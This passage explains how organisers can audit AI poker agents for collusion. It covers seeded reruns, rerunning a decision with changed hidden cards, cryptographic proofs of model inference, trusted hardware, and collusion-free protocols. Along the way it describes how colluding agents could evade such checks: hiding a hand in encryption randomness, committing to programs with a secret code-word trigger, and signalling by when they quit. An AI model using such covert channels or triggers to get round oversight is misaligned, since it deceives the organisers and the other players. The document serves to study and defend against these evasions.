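The seed matters because good poker programs randomise. Suppose a program calls 80% of the time in some situation and folds otherwise. Fixing the seed makes the program repeat its choice when it is rerun in that situation. Otherwise, the operator could explain any suspicious fold as one of the 20%.

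The organiser also has to treat refusing to reveal the files as a violation, or a cheat would refuse. If agents remember earlier hands, the auditor has to rebuild their memories by rerunning the match in order.

### One decision, run three times

In the earlier flush example, the pot holds 450 chips and one operator runs both Ann and Ben. Ben holds the ace and eight of hearts and needs one more heart. Based on the cards he is allowed to see, he should call. But Ann has folded the jack and four of hearts, which makes calling unprofitable. The operator's software takes Ann's folded cards into account, so Ben folds.

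The auditor first runs Ben's committed program with only his permitted observations and his seed. The program calls, but the record shows that Ben folded. So something other than the committed program and its permitted information must have affected the decision.

This doesn't yet establish that Ann's cards were the cause. If the auditor has the software that actually ran for both seats, a second test can show whether they were. The auditor recreates the whole table on an isolated computer and runs the decision twice, changing only Ann's hidden cards. An honest program must choose the same action both times.

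| What the auditor runs | Ann's folded cards | Honest program | Program that secretly receives Ann's cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's program with permitted observations only | Not supplied | Call | Call |
| Whole table as played | Jack and four of hearts | Call | Fold |
| Whole table with one change | Jack and four of clubs | Call | Call |

The auditor has to keep Ann's public fold the same in both runs of the whole table, because with different cards she might have raised, and Ben could honestly respond to a raise. One change of cards may miss a leak that affects Ben's play only when Ann holds other hands, so the auditor should try many. Ben can see six cards, which leaves at most 1,035 possible hands for Ann.

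Unlike the earlier statistical test for card sharing, which needs many similar hands, rerunning the table gives an answer for a single decision. The auditor doesn't have to rerun every decision either. If the operator's cheating changed 60 actions, and the auditor picks 5% of all decisions at random after play, the chance of including at least one of the 60 is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

### What the audit misses

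The audit finds differences between the committed program and the recorded play. It can't find collusion that is already part of the program.

| What the operator does | Can rerunning the program expose it? |
|---|---|
| Passes Ann's cards to Ben during a hand | Yes, if they change Ben's action |
| Replaces the program during play | Yes, if the new program acts differently |
| Picks convenient random numbers after seeing the cards | Yes, if they change an action |
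| Commits to a program that loses to anyone who plays a code word | No |
| Commits to two programs with the same joint plan | No |

Suppose Ben's program folds good hands to any opponent who opens with a certain sequence of bets. Those bets are public, so the auditor includes them in the permitted observations, and the program folds again as it did in the match. Changing Ann's hidden cards doesn't affect that decision. Shared randomness also passes the audit if both programs calculate it from the cards on the board.

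The auditor can look for such plans in the committed files, or change the public bets to see whether Ben plays differently against a stranger. But the auditor doesn't know the trigger, which could be any of a huge number of sequences. The commitments also don't show who controls each seat, so an operator can still submit commitments through nominees unless identity checks uncover the connection.

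### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Rerunning a language model may not reproduce its answer, even if nobody cheated. Most models use *floating-point* numbers, which computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit.

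Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that the result of a calculation can depend on the software used and on how many requests the computer handles together. One changed word can change everything the model writes after it. If each word had a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, an agent that writes 500 words of reasoning before its move would fail to reproduce them exactly about 39% of the time. Many of these differences wouldn't change the move, but some would, and an auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse honest entrants.

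Organisers can avoid this by requiring whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, which gives the same result on any computer. The agent also has to use this version during play. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test in which none of 192 replies generated with floating-point arithmetic fully matched the choices of a whole-number version of the model.

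The whole-number version may also play slightly worse than the original. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next word or word part as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Entrants may not want to show an auditor a model that took years to develop. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be:

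Action = *F*(committed weights, permitted observations, seed)

where *F* is the model's exact calculation.

Checking a proof can be much faster than repeating the calculation, because the checker can test large parts of the calculation at random points. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, and each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *x* and test whether *A*(*Bx*) = *Cx*, which takes 75 million. A false *C* is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems for language models build on random checks like this one.

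By late 2026, such proofs covered large models but still cost much more than running them:

| System | Model | Time to create the proof | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

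Tokens are the words and word parts that a model processes. The zkLLM figures come from a comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The systems used different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the table doesn't rank them. Without a graphics processor, proofs are slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 to 526 seconds for only 16 tokens of text on three sizes of GPT-2, all with under a billion parameters.

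Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to run it, and Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 decisions in a 10,000-hand match and uses 4,096 tokens for each. Proving them all would cost about $1,280 and take one graphics processor 21 days. If the auditor picks 5% of the decisions to be proved after play, the proofs would cost $64 and take just over a day.

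But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so proving this one match could reveal them. Sable is meant for open-weight models, where the weights are already public and the proofs save the auditor from rerunning the model.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, does hide the weights. Help Net Security reports that it takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model. It also needs 39 minutes to prepare a commitment to the weights, which then lasts for about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

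FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and its default proof covers only one generated token. That could be enough for an agent that reads a short description of the hand and answers "fold", but not for one that reasons at length. FlashProve also doesn't check the model's random choices, so a poker agent that randomises would have to receive its random number in the prompt.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tests a method that needs much less computation. The operator commits to every intermediate result of a calculation, then reveals only a sample of them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the sample takes 12 milliseconds. But the operator has to reveal the sampled weights, and a sample gives less certainty than a proof of the whole calculation.

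In a game, the usefulness of any of these proofs depends on the observations given to the model. An operator who writes Ben's prompt can include Ann's cards in it and then prove, correctly, that the committed model folded after reading them. The organiser therefore has to build the prompt from its own record of what Ben could see.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, whose memory even the owner of the computer can't normally read. The processor also signs a statement that identifies the program. Before play, an organiser can compare that statement with the operator's commitment, without seeing the program or waiting for a proof of every move. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a set of such tools for protecting model weights and users' data.

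Trusted hardware could also prevent an operator from seeing its own agents' cards. The organiser would encrypt Ben's cards so that only the program in the protected area could read them, and would accept only a move from that program. The operator could then own both machines without knowing either hand. Neither an audit after play nor a proof of the model's calculation would hide the cards from the operator.

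The organiser has to trust the manufacturer rather than rely on the mathematics. The operator has the computer and can try to attack it physically, or learn something from how long the program takes to run. None of this helps on a poker site for people, since a person has to see the cards to play.

### Preventing hidden signals in encrypted messages

Cryptography can give colluders a new covert channel. Encryption uses random numbers, so there are many valid ways to encrypt the same content, and outsiders can't tell why a player chose one of them. An agent needs 11 bits to reveal its hold'em hand. It can re-encrypt a message with new random numbers until 11 agreed bits of the result encode the hand, which takes about 2,048 attempts on average.

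Lepinski and colleagues designed protocols that remove this channel. They divide the game into two stages:

1. Before the deal, the players make all the random choices that the encryption will need. They can hide messages at this stage, but nobody has any cards to reveal yet.
2. During the game, the rules allow only one valid message for each move. If a player sends anything else, the others notice and stop the game.

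Ann must not know the secret numbers Ben will use, or she could learn his cards from his encrypted messages. The players therefore give one another random numbers in sealed paper envelopes and put all the envelopes on the table before anyone opens one. Ben's secret numbers depend on numbers from every other player, so Ann can't work them out if at least one of those players is honest.

Lepinski and colleagues prove that players can't do this for every game using public messages alone. Their example is a game with three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. The first player sees all three and publicly guesses the colour of the first card. The second player then guesses the second card, and the third player guesses the third. With a secret channel, the first two players can both be right every time. Without one, the first player's guess is their only signal, and the two players average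 at most 1.5 correct guesses between them.

If the players can send only public messages, two colluders can agree on all their secret numbers beforehand. Each can then decode every message sent to the other, which gives them a secret channel.

The envelopes solve this problem for games that end after a fixed number of moves and in which everyone sees every action. Poker qualifies, but no collusion-free protocol of this kind exists for draw poker if players see how many cards the others replace but not which ones.

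### Sending every message through a mediator

Paper envelopes are impractical for players on different continents. In *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (2008), Alwen, shelat and Visconti proposed sending all messages through a mediator that adds randomness to each one. With some kinds of encryption, the mediator can replace an encrypted message with a new encryption of the same content without reading it. If Ben chooses an encryption whose bits encode his hand, the mediator replaces those bits with random bits before the message reaches Ann.

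The players have to trust the mediator to prevent collusion, but not to keep their cards secret. If the mediator is dishonest, colluders can communicate through it, but the protocol still provides the ordinary guarantees of privacy and correct results.

A player can also signal by quitting. In a protocol with 1,024 rounds, choosing when to quit can convey about 10 bits, almost enough to identify a hold'em hand. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) reduced this to one bit by hiding who quit and when. It also extended the method from a few basic two-party tasks to any calculation among any number of parties.

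The same paper describes how an Israeli health fund kept insurance companies from colluding in an auction. The fund searched the bidders for phones and put them in separate rooms, and an auctioneer carried the bids between them. A computer could have replaced the auctioneer, but the separate rooms and searches would still have been necessary.

Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, replace the mediator with trusted hardware devices and a public channel that shows who sent each message. Their protocol prevents additional collusion as long as nobody quits, and they add a penalty to make quitting unprofitable.

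### When one operator sees every screen

All these protocols assume that players have no other way to communicate during the game. Lepinski and colleagues imagine each player inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, able to communicate only with a trusted dealer. An operator with two seats on a poker site violates this assumption because it sees both hands on its own screens. Even a protocol that removed every hidden signal from the game's messages would not prevent that.

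To separate the two seats, the organiser would have to run the agents itself or send their cards only to trusted hardware. But an organiser that runs the agents already controls every message between them, so it can require each agent to choose from a short list of moves and pass on only that choice. This provides most of the protection a mediator would, without special cryptography. Collusion-free protocols are more useful when the players can isolate their agents but have no organiser they all trust. Even then, the agents can follow a joint plan made before the game and signal through their bets, because the definition of collusion-free allows both.
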